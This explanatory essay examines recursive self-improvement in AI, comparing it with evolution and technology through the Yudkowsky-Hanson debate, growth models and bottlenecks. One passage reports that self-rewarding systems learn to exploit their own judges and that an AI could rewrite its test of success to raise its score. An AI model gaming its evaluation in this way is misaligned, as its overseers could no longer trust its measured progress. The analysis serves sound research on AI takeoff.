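# Recursive self-improvement in AI and its precedents in evolution and technology

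## What is recursive self-improvement, and what is a reference class?

Recursive self-improvement in artificial intelligence means AI improving the process that produces better AI. An AI system helps its developers build a more capable system, which helps them build the next, and so on. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a chain in which AI₁ creates AI₂, which creates AI₃, with each system better than the last at intellectual work, including AI research. People who forecast how fast AI will advance usually compare it with older processes, especially biological evolution and ordinary technology. It is unclear whether either contains anything like Ord's chain, and if neither does, the comparisons may be less informative than they seem.

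The idea goes back at least to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design still better machines, and Good wrote that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

There are two reasons to doubt Good's "unquestionably". First, he compares the machine with any one person, however clever, but thousands of people and a worldwide chip industry build today's AI systems. A machine could outdo each of those people individually without outdoing them all together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses a higher standard, defining superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Second, even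 a machine that can build a better machine need not start an explosion, because each gain has to make the next one big enough or quick enough to keep the process going. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may not happen if new ideas become harder to find.

### Levels and loops

Three terms make these arguments easier to follow. The object level is the thing being improved, such as a home baker's recipes. The meta level is the way of improving it, such as changing one ingredient at a time and writing down the result. An improvement loop is a process whose output becomes an input to its own further improvement. The baker's work is an improvement loop because each recipe that works becomes the starting point for the next.

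Her loop runs almost entirely at the object level, because the bread gets better but her way of testing it stays the same. If she starts baking two small loaves side by side, so that she can compare them fresh instead of from memory, that is a change at the meta level, and every later recipe benefits from it. But she has to make that change herself, because the bread can't run baking experiments.

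Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who did most to popularise the term "recursive self-improvement", draws the same distinction for biology in the 2008 essay *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. Cats and butterflies belong to the object level there, natural selection and sexual recombination to the meta level. (Yudkowsky's larger claim, that earlier improving processes all had a "protected meta level" which their own products left almost unchanged, rests on this distinction.)

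In AI, the object level is the models. The meta level is whatever turns one model into the next: researchers, training code, experiments, computers, and the tests used to decide whether a new model is better. When a model writes some of the training code or runs some of the experiments, a product is doing part of the work of the process that made it. This is why people suspect AI is a special case.

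### Three senses of the term

Cunningham and colleagues find that people use the term recursive self-improvement "often inconsistently", and the differences are large enough to change the answer to almost any question about it.

In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement means that a technology contributes to its own improvement. One of Ord's examples is an AI system that designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices. Most of the arithmetic in neural networks is matrix multiplication, so a faster method can reduce the computing time needed to train the next network. Ord uses the term about this broadly, including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains soon fade. This is sensible for studying every possible shape of growth, but it is a poor way to decide whether AI has precedents because, as Cunningham and colleagues remark, the loose definition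 could apply to almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

In a stricter sense, recursive self-improvement means that a system improves its ability to improve. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) describes such a system as one that "gets better at getting better". Yampolskiy distinguishes this from self-modification without improvement, as when some computer viruses rewrite their own code only to escape detection. Other programs tune themselves within a fixed method and soon reach diminishing returns, which Yampolskiy calls weak self-improvement.

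When a compiler that rewrites programs to run faster is applied to its own code, the result is the weak kind of self-improvement, though it is easy to mistake for the strong kind. In Yampolskiy's illustrative figures, the first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and the gains stop after a few more passes. They stop because the faster compiler uses the same techniques as the slower one, so it finds the same improvements, only sooner. On Yampolskiy's account, buying more memory would not count as the strong kind either, but inventing a faster kind of memory would.

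A better candidate is an AI agent (a language model that works towards a goal in a loop, calling on tools as it goes) that rewrites its own program. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) gives the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. Such an agent can in principle change the instructions it uses to choose and test its next change. One has to measure whether the changes make it better at improving itself or just better at programming. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong form as of July 2026.

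However, that verdict depends on where one draws the boundary of the "system". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the loop of recursive improvement can run through a whole research operation, including its people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, and not only through one AI rewriting itself. Seen this way, weak loops are arguably running already, as Genewein and colleagues say, with AI helping to write research code, analyse experiments and design hardware. For them, "self" means only that the process refers back to itself. Yampolskiy notes that if a system replaced most of its code several times over, nobody would be sure what the self was.

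In its most demanding sense, recursive self-improvement means that an AI system carries out the whole process of improving itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, uses the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. An example would be a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that builds the next Claude. "We are not there yet", they write, and they find that AI mainly lacks judgement about which goals to pursue. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, saw a better than 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

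Full automation and getting better at improving can each happen without the other, so the three senses are not successive steps toward runaway progress, though I. J. Good's argument invites that reading. A fully automated laboratory might take longer to build each successor than the one before, because the easy discoveries had already been made. Human researchers, meanwhile, might improve their methods every month with the help of the AI they had built the month before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the disputed term aside for most purposes and ask whether progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs.

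The research literature also uses "self-improvement" loosely. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that terms such as "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" cover quite different ambitions. A model that rereads a draft and fixes a mistake counts as self-improving, and so does an agent that rewrites its own codebase. Nearly all the work in the survey is what they call bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed external standard. The title of *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) contains two useful questions to ask about any claim of self-improvement. The compiler gets faster, but its method stays the same. The faster matrix multiplication improved one ingredient of AI, and people drove the research around it.

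The stricter sense is the useful one for a comparison with evolution and technology, because it concerns the meta level. From here on, "recursive self-improvement" without a qualifier means AI improving the process by which developers, or other AI systems, improve AI. People may still take part in it.

### The two reference classes

A reference class is a set of past cases used to forecast a new one. For example, a homeowner who wants to know how long a new kitchen will take can add up the builder's estimates for each stage, or she can find out how long the last twenty kitchens in the neighbourhood took. Those twenty kitchens are a reference class. They are useful because their times include the delays nobody thought to put in the plan. But somebody has to decide which cases are alike, and a kitchen in a listed building may have little in common with the other twenty.

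Forecasters of AI mostly reach for two classes, and they have decent reasons for both.

Evolution is a relevant precedent because it is the one process known to have produced human-level intelligence. Natural selection has no foresight, and Yudkowsky says it takes hundreds of generations to do anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. Human intelligence arrived fast by that standard. The line from the first *Australopithecus* to modern humans spans roughly four million years, about a thousandth of the history of life. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) applies this history to AI, arguing that large gains in intelligence do not seem to require exponentially more effort each time, because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this version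 of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", though a longer analysis in the same paper reaches much the same conclusion.

*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* disputes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's objection to using human evolution as a precedent for sudden AI progress. He argues that evolution selects for fitness, and greater intelligence only sometimes increases fitness. A sudden rise in intelligence might therefore reflect a change in what evolution was selecting for, rather than a hidden threshold in intelligence itself. AI developers always aim for capability, so on this view their progress should look smoother. Evolution remains a relevant comparison, but the objection makes the speed of human origins much harder to interpret.

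Genewein and colleagues use evolution more loosely, as an analogy for the mechanisms by which AI improves. They compare changes to an AI system's code and hardware designs with genetic evolution, and the build-up of reusable data, tools and papers with cultural evolution. They add a third mechanism, the division of labour among cooperating agents. They also note an important difference, which is that AI systems have fast, fine-grained access to their own "genes", while humans have not had such access to theirs.

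The case for comparing AI to ordinary technology is more straightforward, because AI is a technology that people improve on purpose, mostly in small steps. Genewein and colleagues attribute the falling cost of training AI largely to many incremental changes, with only a few breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the network design behind current language models. Favaro and Clark similarly describe researchers' daily work as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. A forecaster who uses this comparison looks for a steady trend and extends it. Genewein and colleagues cite a well-known version of this view from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI may turn out to be a "normal technology" whose effects are no larger than the internet's and arrive slowly enough for societies to adapt.

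The two reference classes support different forecasts. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes a long-running argument among futurists over whether advanced AI will arrive as a breakthrough within a small group or as a continuous acceleration. Those who expect a breakthrough often cite the rise of humans, while those who expect continuous acceleration often cite the history of technology. If recursive self-improvement means that AI belongs to neither class, each side loses some of its evidence.

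Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year and spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly rise in "effective compute". Suppose AI systems took over the research on algorithms and doubled the threefold figure to six. After five years, a forecast made with the old rate would be too low by a factor of 32. If good ideas ran short instead and the figure halved, the same forecast would be too high by a factor of 32. The doubling and halving are hypothetical, but they show that extrapolating a trend means assuming that whatever has driven improvement will keep working about as well as before.

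It also shows that a process falling outside the old reference classes is no reason to expect an explosion, since the process could also disappoint in new ways. Forecasts based on evolution have the same problem, because they apply the pace of a blind search to one that might one day be run by the AI systems it produces. Yudkowsky, who has relied on the evolutionary record as heavily as anyone, concedes that such analogies are "at best good for qualitative predictions", and some critics doubt that past cases can settle the question at all.

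## Why would recursive self-improvement have no precedent?

The argument that AI belongs in neither reference class developed in June 2008, in blog posts exchanged by Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. They resumed the debate that autumn, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both rounds. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.) Hanson estimated a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and believed Yudkowsky's estimate was above 10%. Much of that difference came from how they interpreted the past.

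### The protected meta level

Yudkowsky starts from the observation that almost every way of assembling a car's parts produces scrap, so anything that reliably produces working cars must be good at finding rare designs among a huge number of useless ones. He calls anything that can do this an optimisation process, and counts both natural selection and human intelligence as examples. He then asks how much each process has itself changed while its products improved.

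Natural selection has changed very little, because the genes it spreads seldom alter how it works. A better amoeba evolves by the same cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection as the amoeba it replaced. Evolution does build on its own results, because each adaptation makes further ones possible, but Yudkowsky still considers this progress at the object level, meaning progress in organisms rather than in the process that improves them.

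Human thought is the second process. Other animals' brains hardly count on this account, because what a cat learns is lost when it dies, and a beaver that can build a dam can't work out how to build a beehive. People can make a huge range of things and pass on their skills through language and writing, so inventions accumulate far faster than adaptations do. But they do this with brains that have the same basic parts as those of the first farmers. The baker in the earlier example could change her recipes, and even how she tested them, but she couldn't redesign her brain.

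Yudkowsky calls this fixed part the protected meta level, and he doesn't claim that the protection is perfect. Evolution's exceptions include cells, DNA and sexual reproduction, which each changed how natural selection works. Sex, for instance, added the shuffling of two parents' genes to the cycle. He says a programmer would find most of these ideas fairly obvious, yet their effects were so large that biologists organise the history of life around them. He also counts writing and science as human exceptions, but thinks they go less deep than people suppose. Whoever first proved Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, did not start thinking like a perfect Bayesian. He also thinks the experimental method contributes less than the brains that use it, since chimpanzees couldn't be taught it.

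Yudkowsky argues that an AI that could rewrite itself down to its machine code would break with all of history since the first thing that copied itself, because its search could change everything that did the searching. Its processor's instructions would stay fixed at first, and the laws of physics would always stay fixed, but in his view those do none of the searching.

If Yudkowsky is right, forecasters who extend historical growth curves are using the wrong graph. Suppose a research institute makes one discovery for every thousand hours of thought, and its staff supply ten thousand hours a year. A chart of its total discoveries over time is a straight line, rising by ten a year. Now suppose each discovery also lets the staff think faster. Each discovery takes as much thinking as before, but the staff do that thinking in less time, so the line bends upward and a forecast that extended the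 old line is too low. Yudkowsky thinks the curves for evolution and the economy come from periods when the improver barely changed, so he would plot improvement against the effort that goes into it rather than against time.

How wrong the old curves would be depends on how much of the improver changes. Yudkowsky imagined a series of drugs that each add five IQ points. Because these would touch the protected level only slightly, he could believe that the world economy, which then doubled about every fifteen years, might start to double every seven. Hanson, extrapolating from earlier growth spurts, expected the next great innovation to cut the doubling time to a month or less. Yudkowsky objected that one figure couldn't be right for both the drugs and an AI that redesigned itself. He thought it was far too fast for the drugs and suspected it was far too slow for the AI.

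Access to its own code would not be enough for an AI to take off. Yudkowsky writes that a weak AI would achieve nothing by trying to rewrite itself, just as a chimpanzee would achieve nothing if told to rewrite its own brain. He also calls the comparison with Earth's history "mere analogic reasoning", because an AI doing AI research would not really be that history folded in on itself.

The claim that an AI able to redesign all of itself would be new is separate from the claim that it would improve quickly. Historical evidence supports the first claim much better than the second, as Hanson's reply showed.

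### Hanson's test against history

In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (June 2008), Hanson tried to restate Yudkowsky's story as a claim that could be checked against the historical record. He read it as a ranking of innovations by level. On this reading, the growth of capability depends most on which optimisation process drives it (natural selection, human brains with culture, or full AI). Changes to how that process works, such as sex or writing, matter less, and object-level inventions that lead to other inventions matter least. If so, the largest accelerations in history should have come with the start of natural selection and of human culture. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought much smaller ones, and everything else smaller still.

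Hanson first checked the fossil record, using a list of its five main events: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), simple cells in filaments (3.5 billion), single cells with a nucleus (1.8 billion), sexually reproducing ones (1.1 billion) and animals (0.6 billion). Perhaps two, presumably cells and sex, belong to the middle rank, and none belongs to the top. He wrote that the arrival of human culture "isn't remotely as noticeable". He accepted that such a poor record can't prove much, and concluded only that it doesn't strongly support the ranking.

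Hanson had better data for recent history. The last three big transitions were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and he estimated that they changed growth rates by similar amounts. If the ranking were right, the first should have had a far larger effect than the other two. The causes didn't seem to fit the ranking either. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write and their writing did little to improve crops, so farming more likely led to writing than the reverse. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that industry had to wait until the economy was large and dense enough to support networks of specialists.

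The fossil half of this test is weak for both events in Yudkowsky's top rank. The latest event on the list is 600 million years old, so we can learn little from its omission of humans, since it also omits trees and dinosaurs. It can't show the start of natural selection either, because, as Hanson himself pointed out, whatever came before cells left no clear fossils. Commenters on Hanson's post also found it odd to call humans inconspicuous. North America's large mammals disappeared at about the time people arrived there, and nobody has dug up pottery or advanced machinery from before human culture. This is a fair complaint about the word "noticeable", but it doesn't support the ranking, because a wave of extinctions shows that humans had a large effect but doesn't show how quickly their abilities were growing.

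The transitions to humans, farming and industry are a better test, though three transitions are very few to establish or refute a pattern. Yudkowsky's main reply, in a November 2008 post called *Observing Optimization*, was that Hanson had measured the wrong thing. Hanson tracked population and resource use, while Yudkowsky had in mind the speed at which a process finds better designs. He gives the example of a new kind of wolf that hunts 20% better than its rivals but burns 10% more energy a day. This better design may displace the old one, but because the supply of rabbits is limited, the same land will then feed fewer wolves.

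He suggests that a better measure of evolution's speed would be how long a new adaptation takes to replace an old one after conditions change. He would be surprised if sex had no effect on that, but it is hard to work out what pattern the effect would leave in the fossils. He wouldn't even say whether the evolution of sex should have produced more species or fewer. Biologists have had similar trouble ranking animals by how advanced they are. George Williams, whom Yudkowsky cites, pointed out that the supposedly simple liver fluke has a far more complicated life cycle than a frog, passing from water to snail to grass to sheep and changing its body at each stage.

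Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about farming than it first appeared. In Yudkowsky's account, farming mattered largely because of what it led to, and he never claimed that writing caused it. His *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) describes how settled farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debts, and those records to writing, while surplus food allowed some people to spend their lives on one subject. He doubts that a hundred times as many people produced a hundred times as much useful thought before writing existed.

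Yudkowsky first treats farming as an object-level trick, then says, once its consequences are in view, that it "may have hit back to the meta level." This is plausible as history, but it makes the theory very hard to test. If we can move an innovation to a higher level after seeing how much it mattered, we will find that the higher levels mattered most.

Yudkowsky wrote that after changes like sex or science "everything proceeds faster from there". When Hanson tried to match those changes to actual accelerations, Yudkowsky said he felt "a bit overinterpreted". Hanson replied in a comment that if past changes at the meta level had no visible connection with past speedups, there is little reason to expect a future one to cause a speedup. I don't think the wolf example answers this. If the quantity Yudkowsky cares about leaves so little trace, history can't support his view any more than Hanson's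 data can refute it.

The remaining argument is causal. A better improver should, other things being equal, improve things faster. Hanson accepts this, but objects that being able to change oneself doesn't mean knowing how to do it well, and that an innovation that brought only the ability might not be among history's great transitions. Yudkowsky makes nearly the same point with his chimpanzee example, so both accept that the ability to change oneself is worth little without the skill to use it.

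The idea that a machine must pass some threshold before its improvements can build on each other is older than Good's essay. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, trace it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who began thinking about machines that build other machines in the late 1940s. He argued that a machine below a certain degree of "complication" can only build something simpler than itself, but that above this level each machine could build a more capable one, and the process might become explosive. Von Neumann never defined complication precisely, and Zhang and colleagues note that there is no single measure of it for language models. This makes it hard to say how close any AI is to such a threshold.

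### Is all technology recursive?

A different reply to Yudkowsky is that technology has always fed on itself, so a self-improving AI would be more of the same. Hanson gives this idea a clear form. Toolmakers use tools, so one type of tool helps to improve a second, which helps to improve a third, which may help to improve the first. Such loops are ordinary. Now and then a set of tools improves together unusually fast, but these bursts normally run out, and Hanson counts no more than three in all of history that substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asks why a small team of AIs should do better than a company that planned to take over the world by improving its own tools in secret. (The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart came closest to trying this, and took over nothing.)

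Later in November 2008, Hanson asked Yudkowsky why only changes to our mental architecture should count as "recursive". He pointed out that many important innovations have widened the range of things people can deliberately change. One possible example is selective breeding, which let people change the inherited traits of wheat and cattle. Each such innovation opens up new ways to grow, yet the growth rate has very rarely changed.

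Some of the commenters went further and denied that the human improver is fixed at all. One argued that people now think with culture and machinery as well as their brains, and that this combination has changed a great deal. Another version of the objection is that brains have been shaping brains for millions of years, because our ancestors chose their mates partly for their intelligence. Yudkowsky has a good answer to the second version, which is that nobody ever chose a mate for a slight mutation in the visual cortex that was useless in itself but would open the way to better mutations in later generations. Mate choice changes which traits selection favours, but selection still acts only on a mutation's immediate effects.

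The point about machinery is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky replies that inventing science is not the same as rewriting one's neural circuits, and that people underrate those circuits because they can't observe them at work. In his best example, an AI that could treat writing a chess program as an ordinary job is asked instead for a better method of storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old method itself, it can install the new one and tackle its next problem with a better memory. A human programmer who designs a better database doesn't improve her own memory. But she does have a better database, and if she relies on it for her work, the difference between her and the AI is one of degree.

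Yudkowsky insists that people should at least agree that inventing farming and rewriting one's own source code are different things before arguing about whether they will turn out alike. Hanson answered that almost anything new can look unprecedented or familiar, depending on which of its features one describes, and that the features that matter are those that predict how it will behave. Hanson is right, and his point applies to both men's arguments. Deciding whether to call farming recursive doesn't show whether AI will grow as the economy did after farming or faster.

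### Which definition does each argument need?

People still disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. The wiki entry *recursive self improvement* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, says that human progress over the past fifty thousand years is self-improvement "but it is not recursive". A contributor to the forum discussion *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* describes a continuum, and notes that some people see an early, partial form in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, because it writes most of the code used to improve it. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists definitions going back to Good's, including two from Jack Clark. The "maximalist" one is the full automation described earlier, while the "prosaic" one is only a compounding speedup in AI laboratories' productivity.

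Recursive self-improvement in the loosest sense covers almost any technology, so it certainly exists and has many precedents. Nothing dramatic follows from this, because most such feedback loops have not measurably changed any growth rate.

If recursive self-improvement requires the method of improvement to improve too, it has few precedents. These are the exceptions that Yudkowsky grants, such as sex, writing and science. An AI that improves some of the methods of AI research would be another such case, so it would not yet be unprecedented.

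Yudkowsky's claim that the old curves stop applying also requires an improver that has almost no fixed part and is good at redesigning itself. The second condition is essential because EURISKO, a program written in the 1980s, came close to meeting the first and still stopped making progress. It could modify the rules by which it modified its rules, and Yudkowsky considered it in one important sense more recursive than either humans or natural selection. A system that met both conditions would have no precedent, but nobody has shown that one exists.

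Most of today's self-modifying systems keep some outer part fixed. *What Improves, Who Drives It* says that even designs that let a program edit its own strategy for making improvements may keep an outer controller or the rule for accepting changes fixed. That counts as a protected meta level by Yudkowsky's standard, because a rule that decides which changes survive does part of the search.

There may also be a good reason for the fixed part. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works best with a reliable way to distinguish better results from worse ones, such as a proof checker, and that systems which reward themselves learn to exploit their own judges. An AI that could rewrite its test of success could raise its score without getting better. Yudkowsky's AI might therefore be a poor design if it literally has no protected level. Most of his argument would still hold for an AI that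 could change its methods but not its test.

Researchers have begun to test whether a revised improver is better at improving. *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes an experiment in which a system called MetaRSI-v1 continued from the same starting point with and without an update to its improver. It gained 7.2 points in the second round with the update and 4.9 without, and over five rounds it gained 26.2 points with updates and 20.7 without. The improver did get better, which is more than most experiments have shown, but the gains still shrank from round to round on both paths. A similar comparison for a system called AIDE² was inconclusive, with three runs of each version ending at about 0.780 and 0.782.

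A common mistake is to use evidence for one definition of recursive self-improvement to support a conclusion about another. Some people infer from AI-written code at the leading laboratories that an explosion is near, but the code is evidence only for the weak loop, and an explosion would require the strong one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that AI doing a growing share of the research doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained process of improvement. Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they reply that technology has always improved itself, which is true of the weak loop but doesn't show how the strong one would behave. Hanson's forecast applies to the strong loop only if a system able to redesign its own thinking would grow much as economies have grown. The rarity of past accelerations gives him some support, but all of them depended on human brains, which nobody could redesign.

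In practice, the part of the improver that can't be redesigned may shrink gradually. An AI laboratory today relies on people, whose brains stay as they are, and on AI systems, which developers replace every few months. As the systems take over more of the research, more of the improver becomes open to redesign. The old curves may not stop applying on any particular day, so a forecaster might do better to ask how much of the work still depends on human brains. If nearly all of it does, the laboratory resembles the economy with Yudkowsky's IQ drugs, where growth gets faster but the old graphs remain a reasonable guide.

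## When does an improvement loop speed up, and when does it fade?

A process that builds on its own results can stop after a few rounds, grow steadily for centuries, or keep getting faster. The outcome depends mostly on how much each improvement contributes to the next and how long each round takes.

### A compiler and an atomic pile

During the 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave a numerical example of a compiler that optimises its own code. Suppose the original compiler can make a program 20% faster in the time allowed. After optimising itself, it runs 20% faster and so finds 20% more improvements in the same time (a simplification that Yudkowsky admits is unrealistic). The next version is therefore 24% faster than the original, the one after that is 24.8% faster, and no later version gets past 25%.

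The limit is the sum of a geometric series. The gains are 20 points, then 4, then 0.8, then 0.16, and so on, each a fifth of the one before. If the total is S, the gains after the first add up to S/5, so S = 20 + S/5 and S = 25.

That fifth is the multiplication factor, k, the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off in the next cycle. When k is below 1, the loop always fades, and a first gain of g grows to a total of g/(1 − k). That total can still be large. With k at 0.9, the compiler's 20 points would have grown to 200, and with k at 0.99, to 2,000.

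Yudkowsky's example of a loop with k above 1 is the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran at the University of Chicago on December 2, 1942. When a neutron split a uranium atom in Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite bricks, the atom released more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. Here k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. A neutron-absorbing rod kept k below 1, and Fermi's colleagues pulled it out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then flattened, much as the compiler's speed does, because every chain that a stray neutron started eventually died out.

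At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches. This raised k to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes instead of flattening. Fermi shut the reaction down 28 minutes later, after about fourteen doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

With k at 1.0006, each generation of neutrons is only 0.06% larger than the last, so one doubling takes about 1,155 generations. The pile doubled in two minutes, so a generation lasted about a tenth of a second on average, which is very slow for neutrons. The average was this long because about 0.6% of the neutrons come late, from the decay of fission products. The pile needed these delayed neutrons to keep going, since the prompt neutrons, which come straight from the splitting atom, gave a k of only 0.9946 by themselves. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached 1.0006, Yudkowsky says, the pile would have doubled every tenth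 of a second, which is 1,200 times as fast with the same k.

k determined whether Fermi's reaction could keep itself going, and the generation time determined whether he had time to stop it. He knew both in advance from the physics of uranium. Someone who kept adding bricks with only the graph of neutron levels to go by would have had no warning that the next few could shorten the doubling time from minutes to a fraction of a second.

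AI forecasters are closer to the person with the graph, because nobody has a comparable theory of how hard it is to improve a mind. Yudkowsky does not offer the pile as evidence about AI, and he points out an important difference. AI researchers look for ways around obstacles, and a capable AI might too, whereas the uranium had no means of pushing the rod back out. Both k and the generation time can therefore change while an AI improvement loop is running.

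### Three kinds of growth

The pile's neutron count rose by more every minute, but its growth rate stayed constant, with the count doubling every two minutes throughout. Any loop with a fixed k above 1 and a fixed generation time grows exponentially in this way, like savings at a fixed interest rate. A loop can therefore sustain itself without accelerating, if accelerating means a rising growth rate.

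Economists describe loops whose growth rate changes with a simple equation:

dA/dt = c × A^e

A is the level reached, which starts at 1, and c is the initial growth rate. The exponent e is the feedback elasticity, the percentage rise in the speed of improvement that follows a 1% rise in the level. Speed is the absolute gain per year, while the growth rate is the percentage gain per year. If e is 1, speed rises in proportion to the level and the growth rate stays the same. If e is below 1, speed rises less than proportionally and the growth rate falls. If e is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising without outside help, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration.

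When e is 1, the solution is A = exp(ct). For any other value of e, it is A = [1 + (1 − e)ct]^(1/(1 − e)), which gives the following levels of A.

| ct | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

If the initial growth rate is 10% a year, ct reaches 1 after ten years and 2 after twenty, when the loop with e = 1.5 reaches infinity. After five years, though, the three loops stand at 1.56, 1.65 and 1.78. Noisy data would make them hard to tell apart, even though one is slowing down and another is speeding up toward infinity.

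Cunningham and colleagues describe growth with e below 1 as "fizzling out", which is a little misleading. The compiler does stop improving, but the loop with e = 0.5 rises forever. It even gains more each year than the year before, although its percentage growth falls. At ct = 0, 2, 4 and 6 its level is 1, 4, 9 and 16, so its gains are 3, 5 and 7. These gains are increasing, so k is above 1, but the ratio between successive gains falls towards 1. With e = 1 the ratio stays constant. With e above 1, either k keeps rising or the cycles keep getting shorter.

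Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence of acceleration. A laboratory that hires twice as many researchers and buys twice as many chips will probably improve its models faster, but it has raised c and may not have changed e. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) makes this point with a "reproduction number" for AI research, the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. This number resembles k, but Burtsev measures capability in logarithms, so a value of 1 marks the same threshold as e = 1, above which percentage gains grow. A system can cross this threshold long before anyone notices, because the growth rate rises very slowly at first.

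Burtsev also shows that the threshold may apply to an industry rather than to any one company. Suppose each improvement at one laboratory leads to an average of 0.6 more there and another 0.6 at a rival that reads its papers or uses its tools, and vice versa. Improvement would fade at either laboratory alone, but the two together have a reproduction number of 1.2.

### The loop through AI capability

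Research had a feedback loop before AI was involved, because what people already know affects how quickly they discover more. Knowledge can speed up discovery by supplying better methods, or slow it because the easy discoveries have already been made. Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of this loop. The loop's elasticity is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady growth has needed more and more researchers.

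AI adds a second loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of its two steps, and the feedback elasticity is the sum of both loops:

e = (effect of existing knowledge on discovery) + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on discovery)

Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let the older loop have a strength of 0.4. Suppose that algorithms 1% better make AI 0.8% more capable, and that AI 1% more capable speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The new loop then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and e is 0.8, so progress slows unless outside inputs grow. If AI later becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.5 rises to 0.9, the new loop reaches 0.72 and e becomes 1.12. Progress now accelerates, although neither loop is strong enough to manage it alone. (On the rough calibration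 by Cunningham and colleagues, today's AI is still below the threshold.)

A loop that passes 1 may not stay above it. If research needs several things at once and AI supplies only some of them, the others become bottlenecks, and gains in AI capability speed up discovery less. The most obvious bottleneck is people. Suppose a project takes ten days and AI cuts nine of them to nothing, but somebody still has to spend the tenth deciding whether the result is worth pursuing. Research can then go at most ten times as fast, however much the AI improves.

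Data may be another bottleneck. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Developers have partly got round this in mathematics and programming, where a model can learn from its own attempts because their success can be checked automatically. This is harder in biology, where the check may require a slow and expensive experiment. AI research looks more like programming in this respect, so a shortage of data may limit the improvement loop less than it limits what AI can do in other fields.

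Bottlenecks can also turn an acceleration into a short spurt. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half of the computing power, and AI is good at improving only the second. Even if the second step no longer needed any computing power, the first would need as much as before, so total efficiency could only double. Spurts are also short when something is already close to its ceiling. For example, code that uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is very likely to help with some parts of model training more than others, which would make spurts common.

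*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a bottleneck inside the AI side of the loop. AI can become more efficient, so that the same chips do more work on the tasks it has already mastered, or more capable, so that it masters a larger share of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, huge numbers of automated researchers end up waiting for humans to do the tasks that AI can't. If only capability improves, a fixed supply of chips has to cover more and more tasks. Progress accelerates only if both improve fast enough, and the slower one limits the pace. In Tadepalli's simulations, the acceleration sustained itself 49% of the time. The model leaves out any shortage of computing power for experiments or training, so this figure is best read as the chance that this particular bottleneck doesn't prevent sustained acceleration.

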